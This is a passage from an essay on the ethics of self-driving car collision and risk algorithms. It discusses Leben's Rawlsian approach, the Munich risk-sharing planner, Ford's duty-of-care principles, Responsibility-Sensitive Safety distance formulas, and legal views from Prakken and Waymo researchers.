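| Swerve into the wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

The car brakes and hits the pedestrians because their 0.05 chance of survival is higher than the passenger's 0.01. On average, nearly three more people die than if it had swerved. If the chances were reversed, the car would swerve. Philosophical Disquisitions reports Leben's reply that every moral rule gives counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that this result might seem less strange to someone who did not know which of the five people she would be.

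The second reply is doubtful. Someone equally likely to be any of the five would have a 24 per cent chance of surviving if the car braked and a 79 per cent chance if it swerved. If she cared about her own survival, she would surely want it to swerve. Rawls didn't let his choosers use such probabilities, but he was designing the basic institutions of a society, where the odds are much less clear.

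Keeling's *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) criticises the same step. Rawls's choosers share out primary goods, things that anyone would want whatever their plans. Survival is such a good, but it is not obvious that a probability of survival is one, so Leben's choosers are picking between gambles. Keeling also appeals to a standard condition on rational choice, the Archimedean property. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble that almost always yields A and very occasionally C should be better than B. People accept such a gamble whenever they cross a road to buy a newspaper, but someone who always maximises the worst outcome would refuse it and stay at home.

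In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) changed how the algorithm handles ties. Suppose the passenger in the example also had a 0.05 chance of surviving the wall. The original version ignored every 0.05 and compared what was left, which was 0.99 on both paths, so the car would have chosen at random. The new version, called leximin, crosses off only one 0.05 from each path. Braking still leaves three pedestrians at 0.05, while swerving leaves nobody below 0.99, so the car swerves. The number of people now counts, but only when the worst prospects are exactly equal. Estimated probabilities will hardly ever match exactly, and if they differed by even a thousandth, the other three pedestrians would again have no effect on the decision.

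Leximin is open to the helmet objection too. Hitting the helmeted rider leaves the worst-off person with a 60 per cent chance of survival, compared with 40 per cent for hitting the other rider, so Leben's car would hit the helmeted rider.

### Leaving the choice to chance

A car that chose at random between a rider with a helmet and one without would not penalise the first for wearing it. Some philosophers go further and think that fairness rules out deciding by the number of people who can be saved. As Katharina Rasmussen describes this view, someone who can save either one person or many should toss a coin or hold some form of lottery.

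The type of lottery makes a large difference to the average number of deaths. If a car must hit either five people or one, a coin toss gives everyone an equal chance of being spared, and three people die on average. A weighted lottery draws one of the six names and spares that person's group. The group of five is then spared five times in six, and 1.67 people die on average. Always sparing the five kills one person, but gives that person no chance of being spared.

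Lin objected that people want automated cars partly because software should make better decisions than a startled human, and a random choice gives up this advantage. His objection is convincing when one collision would be much worse than the other. For example, a car should not choose at random between killing a pedestrian and denting a van. But the objection is weaker when the car has no acceptable reason to prefer one victim, since there is then no better decision to make. Random choice is therefore most useful for breaking ties, provided that somebody decides how nearly equal two collisions must be to count as tied. Staying in the lane would often break the tie too, and would make the car easier for others to predict.

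### Small risks in ordinary traffic

These proposals all apply once somebody is about to be hurt. In 2019 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, whose surveys on sacrificing passengers began much of this research, pointed out that cars distribute danger long before that. When a car drives between a truck and a cyclist, moving away from the truck makes its passenger slightly safer and the cyclist slightly less safe. Almost every time, nothing happens, but over billions of miles the car's position in the lane affects how many of the people killed are passengers and how many are cyclists. Bonnefon and his colleagues called this the statistical trolley dilemma.

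They compared it to the bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a car that protects the vehicle but makes it more dangerous to pedestrians. Regulators can restrict bull bars because of the injuries they cause across all crashes, without deciding who should die in any particular one. They could treat lane positions the same way. A 2014 Google patent described a car in the middle lane of a freeway moving away from a large truck on its left and closer to a small car on its right. This may well reduce total harm, but it shifts some risk to the people in the small car, who never agreed to it.

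Krügel sees an opportunity for connected automated cars to manage risk more deliberately than human drivers acting on impulse. To do this, a planner needs a numerical estimate of each person's risk and a rule for comparing ways of sharing out the risk.

### An algorithm for sharing out risk

The most detailed proposal comes from the Technical University of Munich. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Using probabilities allows finer comparisons between options than traditional ethical theories do. Poszler says in a press release on Presseportal that those theories had led to "a dead end", because in many traffic situations every option violates some principle.

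For each candidate path, the planner calculates a risk for every road user. A neural network predicts where the other road users will go. For each moment, it predicts a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of less likely positions around it. The planner uses this spread and the vehicles' shapes to calculate the probability of a collision.

Harm runs from 0 to 1. It depends mainly on how abruptly the crash would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

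Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car doing 40 km/h hits a cyclist doing 15 km/h in the same direction, and she and her bicycle weigh 90 kg, her speed changes by 23.6 km/h and the car's by 1.4. The planner converts this into harm with

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

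The constants come from American crash records and reflect how often such crashes cause serious injury. One set applies to people inside vehicles and another to pedestrians and cyclists, and *c_area* depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The model excludes property damage, age and sex.

Each person's risk on a path is the highest value that probability times harm reaches at any moment. The planner then applies a maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a path above this limit only if every path exceeds it, so the limit works like a hard constraint with a fallback. Among acceptable paths, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and progress. If no path is acceptable, it ignores comfort and progress and considers only

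J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The four terms are:

- **Total risk (J_B):** the average of everyone's risks.
- **Equality (J_E):** the average difference in risk between any two people.
- **The worst-off (J_M):** the greatest harm that anybody might suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- **Responsibility (J_R):** the sum of each person's risk multiplied by a number *r*, from 0 to just under 1, for their share of responsibility for the danger.

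The planner discounts the risk to people who bear responsibility for the danger, such as a driver who is breaking traffic rules. Drivers of heavy vehicles also carry a little responsibility because of the danger their vehicle's mass creates, as do drivers who had the best opportunity to avoid the crash, such as someone following too closely. Geisslinger and colleagues intend the discount never to give the car a reason to endanger someone, but the formula in their preprint could do so because it divides the total risk, but not the discount, by the number of people. With three people present and *r* at 0.5, more risk to the responsible person would lower the average-risk part of the cost. Dividing the discount by the number of people as well would fix this.

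The worst-off term uses harm rather than risk, so it considers how badly someone could be hurt but not how likely that is, which can change what the car does. The power γ is meant to keep the term from having too much influence.

### One choice between two paths

Suppose the car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. Path A passes close to the cyclist, and path B swings wide. The risks below are invented, and far higher than a real car should accept.

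| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 0.009 |
| Total risk | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| Largest individual risk | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Average difference between two people | 0.011 | 0.003 |

If only total risk mattered, the car would take path A. Path B is better for whoever faces the most risk and spreads the risk more evenly, but it does this by exposing an oncoming driver who was in no danger and making the passenger's risk six times as high. With equal weights on total risk and equality, path A scores 0.016 and path B scores 0.010. The car chooses the lower score, so it swings wide along path B.

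Applying the worst-off term also requires the harm behind each risk. For example, path A might carry a 4 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.4 to her. Path B might cut that chance to 1 per cent but add a 1.5 per cent chance of hitting the oncoming car, with a harm of 0.6 to its driver and 0.4 to the passenger. These figures produce the risks in the table, leaving out the passenger's tiny risk if the car hits the cyclist on path B. The greatest possible harm is now 0.4 on path A and 0.6 on path B. With γ at 1 and equal weights, path A scores 0.42 and path B 0.61. The lower score is better, so the car passes close to the cyclist after all.

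So a term meant to protect the worst-off has left the person at greatest risk worse off. The car doesn't choose path B again until γ rises to nearly 10. If the term had used the largest individual risk, it would have favoured path B from the start.

Other parts of the algorithm could also decide between the two paths. A limit of 0.01 on the acceptable risk to any one person would rule out path A. If the oncoming driver were speeding and had an *r* of 0.5, only half of his risk would count, and path B's total would fall to 0.0145, below path A's 0.017. In practice, the car could usually stay behind the cyclist until the road is clear. Geisslinger and colleagues use a similar overtaking case to show how the limit on risk should work.

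### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a standard planner that ignored risk and a "selfish" one that minimised only the risk to its own car. They gave equal weight to all the principles they tested.

The comparison covered the 100 highest risks for each group, since nearly all the others were close to zero. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner imposed clearly lower risks on other road users than the selfish one did, especially on pedestrians and cyclists, while the risk to its own car stayed about the same. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks, because they have no vehicle to protect them.

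The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, though there were too few crashes to conclude much. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term, which remains the least tested part of the algorithm and probably the most controversial.

Others have since built on this work. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) keeps the general method but changes the network that predicts other road users' paths. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use the same cost terms, except responsibility, in a learned driving system. Their agent earns rewards for steady progress and smooth driving, loses points for collisions, and must also keep its accumulated risk cost below a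 limit. Because risky moments are rare in recorded traffic, the training repeats them more often than ordinary ones.

They trained the agent on 1,300 scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the average risks were:

| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to its own car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with no risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish, counting only its own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
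| Ethical, counting everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The ethical agent reduced the risk to others by 82 per cent compared with the standard agent, and it was also safer for its own passengers than the selfish agent. In one scene, the standard agent squeezed past a cyclist on a two-way road, while the ethical agent waited behind. This suggests that in ordinary traffic, keeping a distance often protects both passengers and others. With the loosest limit, however, the selfish agent was slightly safer for its own car (0.025 against 0.031).

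These numbers somewhat overstate how well the method works. Li and Okhrin scored the agents with the risk formula they had used to train two of them. The formula also took the future paths of pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings, with some random error added, whereas a real car would have to predict them. A separate check was encouraging, though, because the ethical agent was rarely within two seconds of a collision while imposing a high risk on somebody, and less often than the standard agent.

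### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the acceptable limit open. They think a social consensus should settle them, and that the answer might differ between countries or even individuals. Their equal weights were only an example.

Equal weights don't necessarily give principles equal influence, because the effect of a weight depends on the size of the number it multiplies. In the overtaking example, the terms for total risk and equality had values of around a hundredth, while the worst-off term had a value of around a half. With equal weights, the decision therefore depended almost entirely on the worst-off term. A regulator who asked a manufacturer for equal weights could easily get a car that took almost no account of the other two principles.

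The weight on progress also matters because it helps determine how much risk to others a car may add to save its passenger time. Governments already price this trade-off. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing each prevented death at $9.4 million and an hour of travel time at $13.30 per person. At those rates, one life is worth about 707,000 hours, so a car could impose an extra one in 250 million chance of killing a cyclist to save its passenger ten seconds.

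A single total can also hide conflicts between the principles. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) criticises current methods for not making these conflicts explicit. Its system scores a planned path separately against different human reasons, such as safety, comfort and obeying the law, and triggers replanning if a score falls too low. Separate scores would show that path A did better on total risk and path B on equality, but not which path the car should take.

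### How good the estimates are

The calculation depends on small probabilities that are hard to check. If the chance of hitting the oncoming car on path B were 3 per cent instead of 1.5, its driver's risk would be 0.018 and the passenger's 0.012. Path B would then have twice the total risk of path A and a higher maximum. A planner would need very accurate predictions to tell these cases apart within a second.

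Geisslinger and colleagues model only uncertainty about where other road users will go, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They leave out errors in detecting and locating people, such as those that preceded Elaine Herzberg's death. They also take each risk as the highest value reached at any moment, so following a cyclist too closely for ten seconds can score the same as doing so for one second.

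Some of the inaccuracy in harm models is deliberate. A model that ignores age will underestimate the danger to a 70-year-old driver, given the crash statistics that Goodall cites. Including age would improve the estimate, but it would also mean treating people differently because of a personal characteristic. Leben would let his software use age and size if sensors could supply them, and otherwise have it assume average values. Using age to give an elderly pedestrian more room seems harmless when there is plenty of space, but when space is tight it leaves less room for somebody younger.

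### Whether small risks remove the dilemma

Imposing a slight risk on someone is morally different from choosing to kill them. Everyone who drives puts others at some risk, and most people accept this because they benefit from travelling too. A rule that gives cyclists a little more room and oncoming drivers a little less does not single anyone out as a victim. Over time, many people will be affected by it both as cyclists and as drivers, though a cyclist who never uses a car gets less in return.

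Small risks still add up to injuries. If passing ten centimetres closer added a one in ten million chance of seriously injuring a cyclist, and a national fleet passed cyclists two billion times a year, about 200 more cyclists would be seriously injured each year. Nobody could say in advance who they would be, but whoever chose the distance would have good reason to expect the injuries. Keeling is right that calculating with probabilities does not settle how to value the outcomes. People can agree more easily on a passing distance than on who should be harmed, and regulators have long set speed limits on this basis.

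The algorithm can also decide dilemma cases, because the probabilities can rise to 1. In the tunnel problem, suppose that driving on would do 0.9 harm to the child and none to the passenger, while hitting the wall would do 0.7 harm to the passenger, who has a seat belt and an airbag, and none to the child. Both paths would exceed any sensible risk limit, so the algorithm would choose by risk cost alone. The total risk, equality and worst-off terms all favour hitting the wall. A discount for the child's responsibility in running out would narrow the gap but not close it, provided that the planner divides the discount by the number of people. The car would hit the wall partly because its passenger was better protected, much as crash optimisation would choose to hit the rider with the helmet. Its developers might have chosen the weights with only everyday manoeuvres in mind, such as passing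 a cyclist.

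## Driving norms: traffic law, duty of care and safe distances

Someone has to choose the weights and limits for all the algorithms that distribute risk. Chris Gerdes, the Stanford engineer who once proposed rules that put pedestrians first, now thinks that legislators and courts have already made most of the moral choices a car needs. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he traces this view to Ford's policy of always following the law. He and colleagues at Ford asked whether the policy applies to automated driving, and whether it is ever ethical for a car to break a traffic law. They concluded that a century of traffic codes, court decisions and jury instructions amounts to a social contract between road users. A car that follows this contract would not need a separate set of moral rules.

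### The duty of care

The duty of care is each road user's legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), the paper from the Ford project, starts from this duty as it appears in American law. Each state has its own traffic code, but all of them draw on a model text, the Uniform Vehicle Code. It requires drivers to stay in one lane as nearly as practicable, and not to drive faster or follow other vehicles more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". Drivers must also take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians, regardless of the other rules, so a driver with a green light must still brake for someone crossing against a red one.

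Under California's standard jury instructions, drivers must keep a lookout and control their speed and movement, and failing to use reasonable care is negligence. The instructions cite a 1959 case in which the court held that reasonable care can include swerving as well as braking, if swerving would be a reasonable way to avoid the collision. So the law does not support Davnall's advice always to brake in a straight line, though in many emergencies both would lead to the same manoeuvre.

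In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals considered what it means to drive "as nearly as practical" within a single lane. It said that a driver can leave the lane to some degree without committing an offence if this is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed out of a bike lane. An engineer could fairly apply the same reasoning to a pedestrian or a fallen ladder.

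Other decisions are stricter. A Florida court held that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a police stop. Florida also presumes that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent, but that driver can rebut this by showing, for example, that the car in front stopped unexpectedly. Each ruling binds only the courts of its own state, and very few traffic disputes reach an appeal, so engineers can find clear answers to only some of their questions.

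### Breaking a rule out of necessity

The necessity defence covers cases where the traffic code plainly forbids the only manoeuvre that would prevent an injury. The defendant admits breaking the rule but argues that nothing else would have prevented a greater harm. In a 1987 California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

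Florida's jury instructions set out six conditions for the defence:

1. The defendant reasonably believed that there was a danger or emergency, and had not intentionally caused it.
2. It threatened significant harm to the defendant or somebody else.
3. The harm was real, imminent and impending.
4. The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid it except by committing the offence.
5. The defendant committed the offence out of necessity, to avoid the danger.
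6. The harm avoided outweighed the harm caused.

Suppose a car crosses a double yellow line to avoid a child. If the other lane is visibly empty, the manoeuvre probably meets all six conditions. If braking would have been enough, the manoeuvre fails the fourth condition. If the car swerves into a part of the road it cannot see, nobody can say how much harm it risked, and D'Amato and colleagues warn that a court might then call the swerve negligent.

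They treat the first condition differently because it concerns how the emergency arose. If the car caused the emergency through its own mistake, the defence might fail in court, but the car should still avoid the child.

D'Amato and colleagues read the duty of care strictly: the car owes it to each person separately, and may not breach it towards one person to get a better result for others. On this reading, the sixth condition does not permit crash optimisation, though it could seem to, since killing one person to save five causes less harm than it avoids. The weighing of harms then concerns only whether there will be a collision at all.

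This reading goes further than the wording of the Florida conditions, so it is partly a moral choice. D'Amato and colleagues support it with a 1985 paper by Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued that rights trump utility. But Thomson still thought at that time that the bystander was permitted to divert the trolley towards the one person, which is close to what this reading forbids.

### The ranked principles

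The paper turns this interpretation into four principles for an automated driving system, in order of priority:

- **Principle 0:** Maintain a strict duty of care to every road user, and never breach the duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1:** Set aside a traffic rule if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the rule would lead to greater harm, and breaking it would not breach the duty of care to anyone else.
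- **Principle 2A:** Otherwise, obey every explicit traffic rule.
- **Principle 2B:** Where a rule calls for judgement, choose manoeuvres that help traffic to move, as long as they create no unreasonable risk.

Under Principle 1, a car could exceed the speed limit to avoid an oncoming vehicle if braking would not help. Under Principle 2A, it could not exceed the limit just to finish changing lanes, although many human drivers do. Principle 2B applies, for example, when a code prohibits crossing into the opposite lane except to get round an obstruction. The car may treat a double-parked van as an obstruction and go round it when the way is clear.

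D'Amato and colleagues accept that strictly obeying traffic rules may slow their cars down. They want a developer who thinks a rule is pointless to raise it with the regulator instead of quietly programming the car to ignore it. They also see a public benefit, because every car built this way will slow down when a city lowers a speed limit.

### Three envelopes around the car

To apply the principles, the motion planner must determine when another road user is too close. D'Amato and colleagues draw three nested boundaries around the car.

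The outermost envelope around the car is the ride comfort envelope. If another road user comes inside it, the car may have to brake or steer more sharply than its passengers would like. The duty of care envelope comes next and marks the smallest distance that still counts as reasonable care. Its size depends on speed, road surface and who the other road user is. When somebody enters it, one party has breached its duty to the other. The collision envelope is at or just outside the car's bodywork, with a small margin for sensor error.

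The paper calls a person or object involved in an actual or predicted breach the imminent hazard. The planner looks about ten seconds ahead and responds as follows:

| Situation | Path the planner looks for first | What it gives up if there is no such path |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal conditions | Comfortable, lawful, and at a proper distance from everyone | Comfort |
| Predicted breach of duty, but no collision | Lawful, and at a proper distance from everyone | Distance from the hazard, which it restores within a reasonable time |
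| Imminent collision | Avoids the collision, lawful, and at a proper distance from everyone else and, if possible, the hazard | First distance from the hazard, then obedience to the traffic code |

If the planner breaks the traffic code, the path must end with the car obeying the code again or stopped somewhere safe. Otherwise, a planner that looks ten seconds ahead could avoid one collision by steering into another in the eleventh second. If no path avoids the collision, the car brakes and steers as hard as it can to make the impact less severe. It may never bring a new person inside the duty of care envelope.

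The paper also proposes that if a sensor failure makes the car lose sight of a hazard just before a predicted collision, the car should assume the hazard is still there. The software in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg did nearly the opposite when it discarded the record of her earlier movement.

### Two pedestrian scenarios

In the paper's worked example, a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of a car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. The paper gives no speeds, but suppose the car is doing 70 km/h and the pedestrian is 26 metres ahead. By the earlier braking and swerving figures, the car needs 29 metres to stop and 23 metres to move 2 metres sideways. If it stays in its lane and brakes, it will hit the pedestrian at about 27 km/h.

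In the first scenario, the oncoming lane is empty. The planner finds no lawful path that avoids the collision, so under Principle 1 it may consider unlawful ones. The car crosses the double yellow line because this would avoid the pedestrian without endangering anyone else, and the car could then return to its own lane.

In the second case, another car is approaching in the oncoming lane. Crossing the line would bring that car inside the duty of care envelope, so the planner rejects that maneuver. The automated car brakes as hard as it can and steers within its lane if that helps, but still hits the pedestrian.

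Gerdes reasons that the people in the oncoming car have done nothing wrong, so the automated car should try to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. He adds that nobody can predict in a fraction of a second how badly each person would be hurt. The number of people makes no difference, so the automated car would also stay in its lane if five pedestrians had stepped out.

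This reverses the rules Gerdes proposed with Thornton in 2016, which allowed a car to hit another vehicle if that was the only way to avoid a pedestrian. Under those rules, the car could have crossed the line in the second scenario.

The principles also settle several standard dilemma cases. In Keeling's example, the car may not accelerate into the skidding motorcyclist to protect the crowd. When a truck is heading for a car with five passengers, the car may not escape onto a pavement where someone is walking. In the tunnel problem, the duty of care envelope applies to objects as well as people, so the car should not plan to hit the wall. It brakes while still heading towards the child, whereas the Munich risk algorithm, with the figures used earlier, would steer the car into the wall.

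D'Amato and colleagues explain the principles with diagrams but do not report testing a planner that follows them. In early 2023, Ford was using the work to develop requirements for automated vehicles, according to Stanford HAI.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The duty of care envelope needs a specific distance, which "reasonable and prudent" does not supply. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving technology company, had already proposed a way to calculate it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care.

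They wanted a proof because they thought test driving could never supply enough evidence. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident in every million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are less than one per cent of that distance.

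No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision. On a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, it cannot stop one of them from driving into it. RSS therefore sets out to ensure that the car never *causes* a collision. It formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Never run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Move in front of another driver only when there is enough room.
3. Do not insist on right of way when somebody fails to yield it.
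4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

#### The safe following distance

For the first rule, RSS imagines a bad but plausible sequence of events. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and might even be speeding up during that time. It then brakes, but only moderately. The safe distance is the smallest gap that would still prevent a collision:

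d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here

- *d* is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car (if the formula gives a negative number, *d* is zero);
- *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time;
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- *b_min* is the least braking the rear car must then apply;
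- *b_max* is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car might brake at 8 m/s².

- While responding, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop.
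- The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. At 20 m/s, a car covers that distance in about two seconds, which is the gap many driving instructors teach.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions about braking:

| Assumption | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², front car at up to 8 | 40.4 m |
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
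| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², front car could stop dead | 65.4 m |

A developer who assumes that other cars brake gently gets a shorter gap and smoother traffic, but the safety guarantee fails if one of them brakes harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed braking values, because these determine what drivers may reasonably expect of one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates RSS into a logic of obligations, where it amounts to an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The boundary between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a society accepts.

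#### The proper response

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance, and both drivers must then make a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than *b_max*. A similar formula gives the safe distance between cars side by side. If they drift too close, they must stop moving towards each other.

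A car can work out its proper response to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit. The proof that this prevents collisions starts with two cars at a safe distance, which cannot collide without first entering a dangerous situation. If both then respond properly, they will either return to a safe distance or stop before they touch, and the same argument applies the next time the gap closes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that if all road users followed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), there would be no collisions.

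Others have checked part of this result by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the rules for distance ahead and behind do not collide. Like the original proof, this one concerns the cars' decisions and does not guarantee that the sensors will detect the car in front.

#### Who is to blame

RSS also assigns blame for a collision to any road user that failed to make the proper response. In a rear-end collision, the rear car is usually to blame, but not if the front car had just cut in too closely. Even when another driver is in the wrong, the automated car must try to avoid the collision if it can do so without breaking the rules towards anyone else. Principle 0 places much the same limit on the Ford car.

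Sometimes nobody in the collision is clearly responsible. Suppose car A follows car B at a safe distance. B swerves at the last moment around a car stopped in the road, and A hits it. A was entitled to assume that B was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. B broke the rules but was not in the collision.

Hidden pedestrians present a similar problem, because a driver who assumed that a child might sprint out from behind every parked car could hardly move. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden people will not enter the road faster than a set speed. Whether the Waymo car would be at fault under RSS for the Santa Monica collision depends partly on the maximum pedestrian speed assumed for a street beside a school at drop-off time.

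#### Why RSS may ask for more than the law

D'Amato and colleagues think the RSS following distance is considerably longer than the legal duty of care requires. RSS is meant to guarantee that no collision occurs, while the law requires only reasonable care. D'Amato and colleagues do not give the minimum legal distance, and the table above shows that the size of the difference depends on the braking figures.

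Requiring too large a gap between cars can be dangerous in an emergency. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of an automated car doing 20 m/s. The next lane runs in the same direction and is empty except for a car 30 metres back, travelling at the same speed. A planner that requires a 40.4-metre gap will stay in its lane and brake towards the pedestrian, while one that accepts 25 metres as reasonable care can change lanes and miss the pedestrian.

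D'Amato and colleagues recommend basing the duty of care envelope on how other people can reasonably be expected to behave, not on extreme manoeuvres. A company may still choose larger distances, such as those in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), but its vehicles may then have fewer ways to escape.

### Whether law and ethics ask for the same thing

The Ford principles are based on the assumption that a car that meets its legal duties also meets its ethical ones. Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher on artificial intelligence and law, had argued for something similar in his 2017 paper *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, which holds that legal and ethical requirements for automated vehicles "almost completely coincide". Traffic law exists to make traffic safe and efficient, and he thinks the ethics of driving must be based on the same two values.

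Prakken responds to the objection that it is sometimes right to break the law by arguing that the law usually allows for such cases already. For example, Dutch law lets a driver go through a red light to get an injured person to hospital in time, if he can do so safely. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids endangering or obstructing traffic, also creates an exception to more specific rules when following them would be dangerous.

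Driving too cautiously can also break the rules. Police in California once stopped a Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with a long queue behind it. Prakken thinks the same behaviour would violate Article 5.

His main evidence comes from Dutch rules on compensation. If a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, its owner must pay unless the accident was due to *force majeure*, meaning circumstances nobody could reasonably be expected to guard against. Courts rarely accept this excuse. They expect drivers to allow for cyclists without lights and for people who suddenly cross the road. If the victim is under 14, the excuse works only if the child was reckless to a degree bordering on intent. When two motor vehicles collide, only a "perfect driver" can escape liability entirely.

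Prakken concludes that developers should work first on careful, anticipatory driving and worry less about the kind of moral algorithms that Bonnefon and colleagues asked the public about. The dilemmas those algorithms are meant to resolve hardly ever appear in Dutch case law. The closest case he found involved a driver who swerved at night to avoid a roe deer and hit another car. The Dutch Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to choose a real risk of serious injury to himself.

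This is good advice for everyday driving, as the Santa Monica collision suggests. But the compensation rules are weaker evidence about ethics than Prakken suggests. An owner may have to pay even if the driver was not negligent, because Dutch law puts the cost of the danger on those who bring motor vehicles onto the road. The owner of a car that hits a child running out from behind a parked van would almost certainly have to pay, even though the car might be blameless under RSS. Dilemma cases also rarely reach the courts, so there are few judgments from which to tell whether law and ethics agree about them.

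### Good driving beyond the rules

Supporters of driving norms disagree about minor violations. The Ford principles allow a car to break an explicit rule only to avoid an imminent collision, and Gerdes says there is no legal basis for speeding just because everyone else does. But Prakken describes good automated driving as guided by rules rather than governed by them. He thinks it can be socially acceptable to keep up with a queue of cars going slightly over the limit, or to pass a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nothing is coming.

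*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), a study based on interviews with experts, is closer to Prakken's view. It proposes a framework that puts safety first but permits limited, justified departures from the law when strict obedience would undermine other important values. Some of the reasons the experts gave for following rules have little to do with avoiding crashes. For example, when a car visibly obeys the law, other people can see that they are being treated fairly.

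California's regulations fall somewhere in between. Manufacturers must certify that their cars obey the vehicle code except when breaking it is necessary to enhance the safety of passengers or other road users. The exception does not require an imminent collision, so it seems to allow more than Principle 1 does.

Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues look for a broader account of good driving in *Being good (at driving)* (2025). Most of them work for Waymo, which has an interest in how people judge its cars. They begin with Henry Bliss, who in 1899 became the first person to die after being hit by a car in the United States. He had just stepped off a streetcar in New York, and a parked truck had forced the car to pass unusually close. The driver broke no traffic law, because the city had no traffic code yet. But perhaps he should have expected passengers to step off and slowed down for them.

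Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call good driving "Drivership" and define it by what road users expect of one another. They distinguish three kinds of expectation. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what people will do, such as that some drivers will speed, and normative expectations are beliefs about what people ought to do. Furtherance expectations concern what drivers could do to improve the roads, even if nobody yet demands it.

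After a minor collision on a freeway, people might expect the other driver to flee, even though they think both drivers ought to pull over onto the shoulder. It might be safer still for both to take the next exit and stop there. Under drivership, a car should meet the normative expectations that society widely shares, as long as it is physically and technically able to. A company therefore cannot excuse speeding by saying that everybody does it.

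Some of these expectations concern courtesy more than safety. Cutting in front of another driver with plenty of room may be safe but still rude, and what counts as rude varies from place to place. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues put safety first, so Drivership requires safe driving but not courtesy. Waving a pedestrian across in front of a fast-moving lane, though courteous, would presumably fail this test.

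Engineers measure how well a car meets such expectations by comparing it with a reference model, a computer simulation of how a good driver would respond. Waymo's version represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. The company relied on a model of this kind when it claimed that an attentive human would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at 14 mph.

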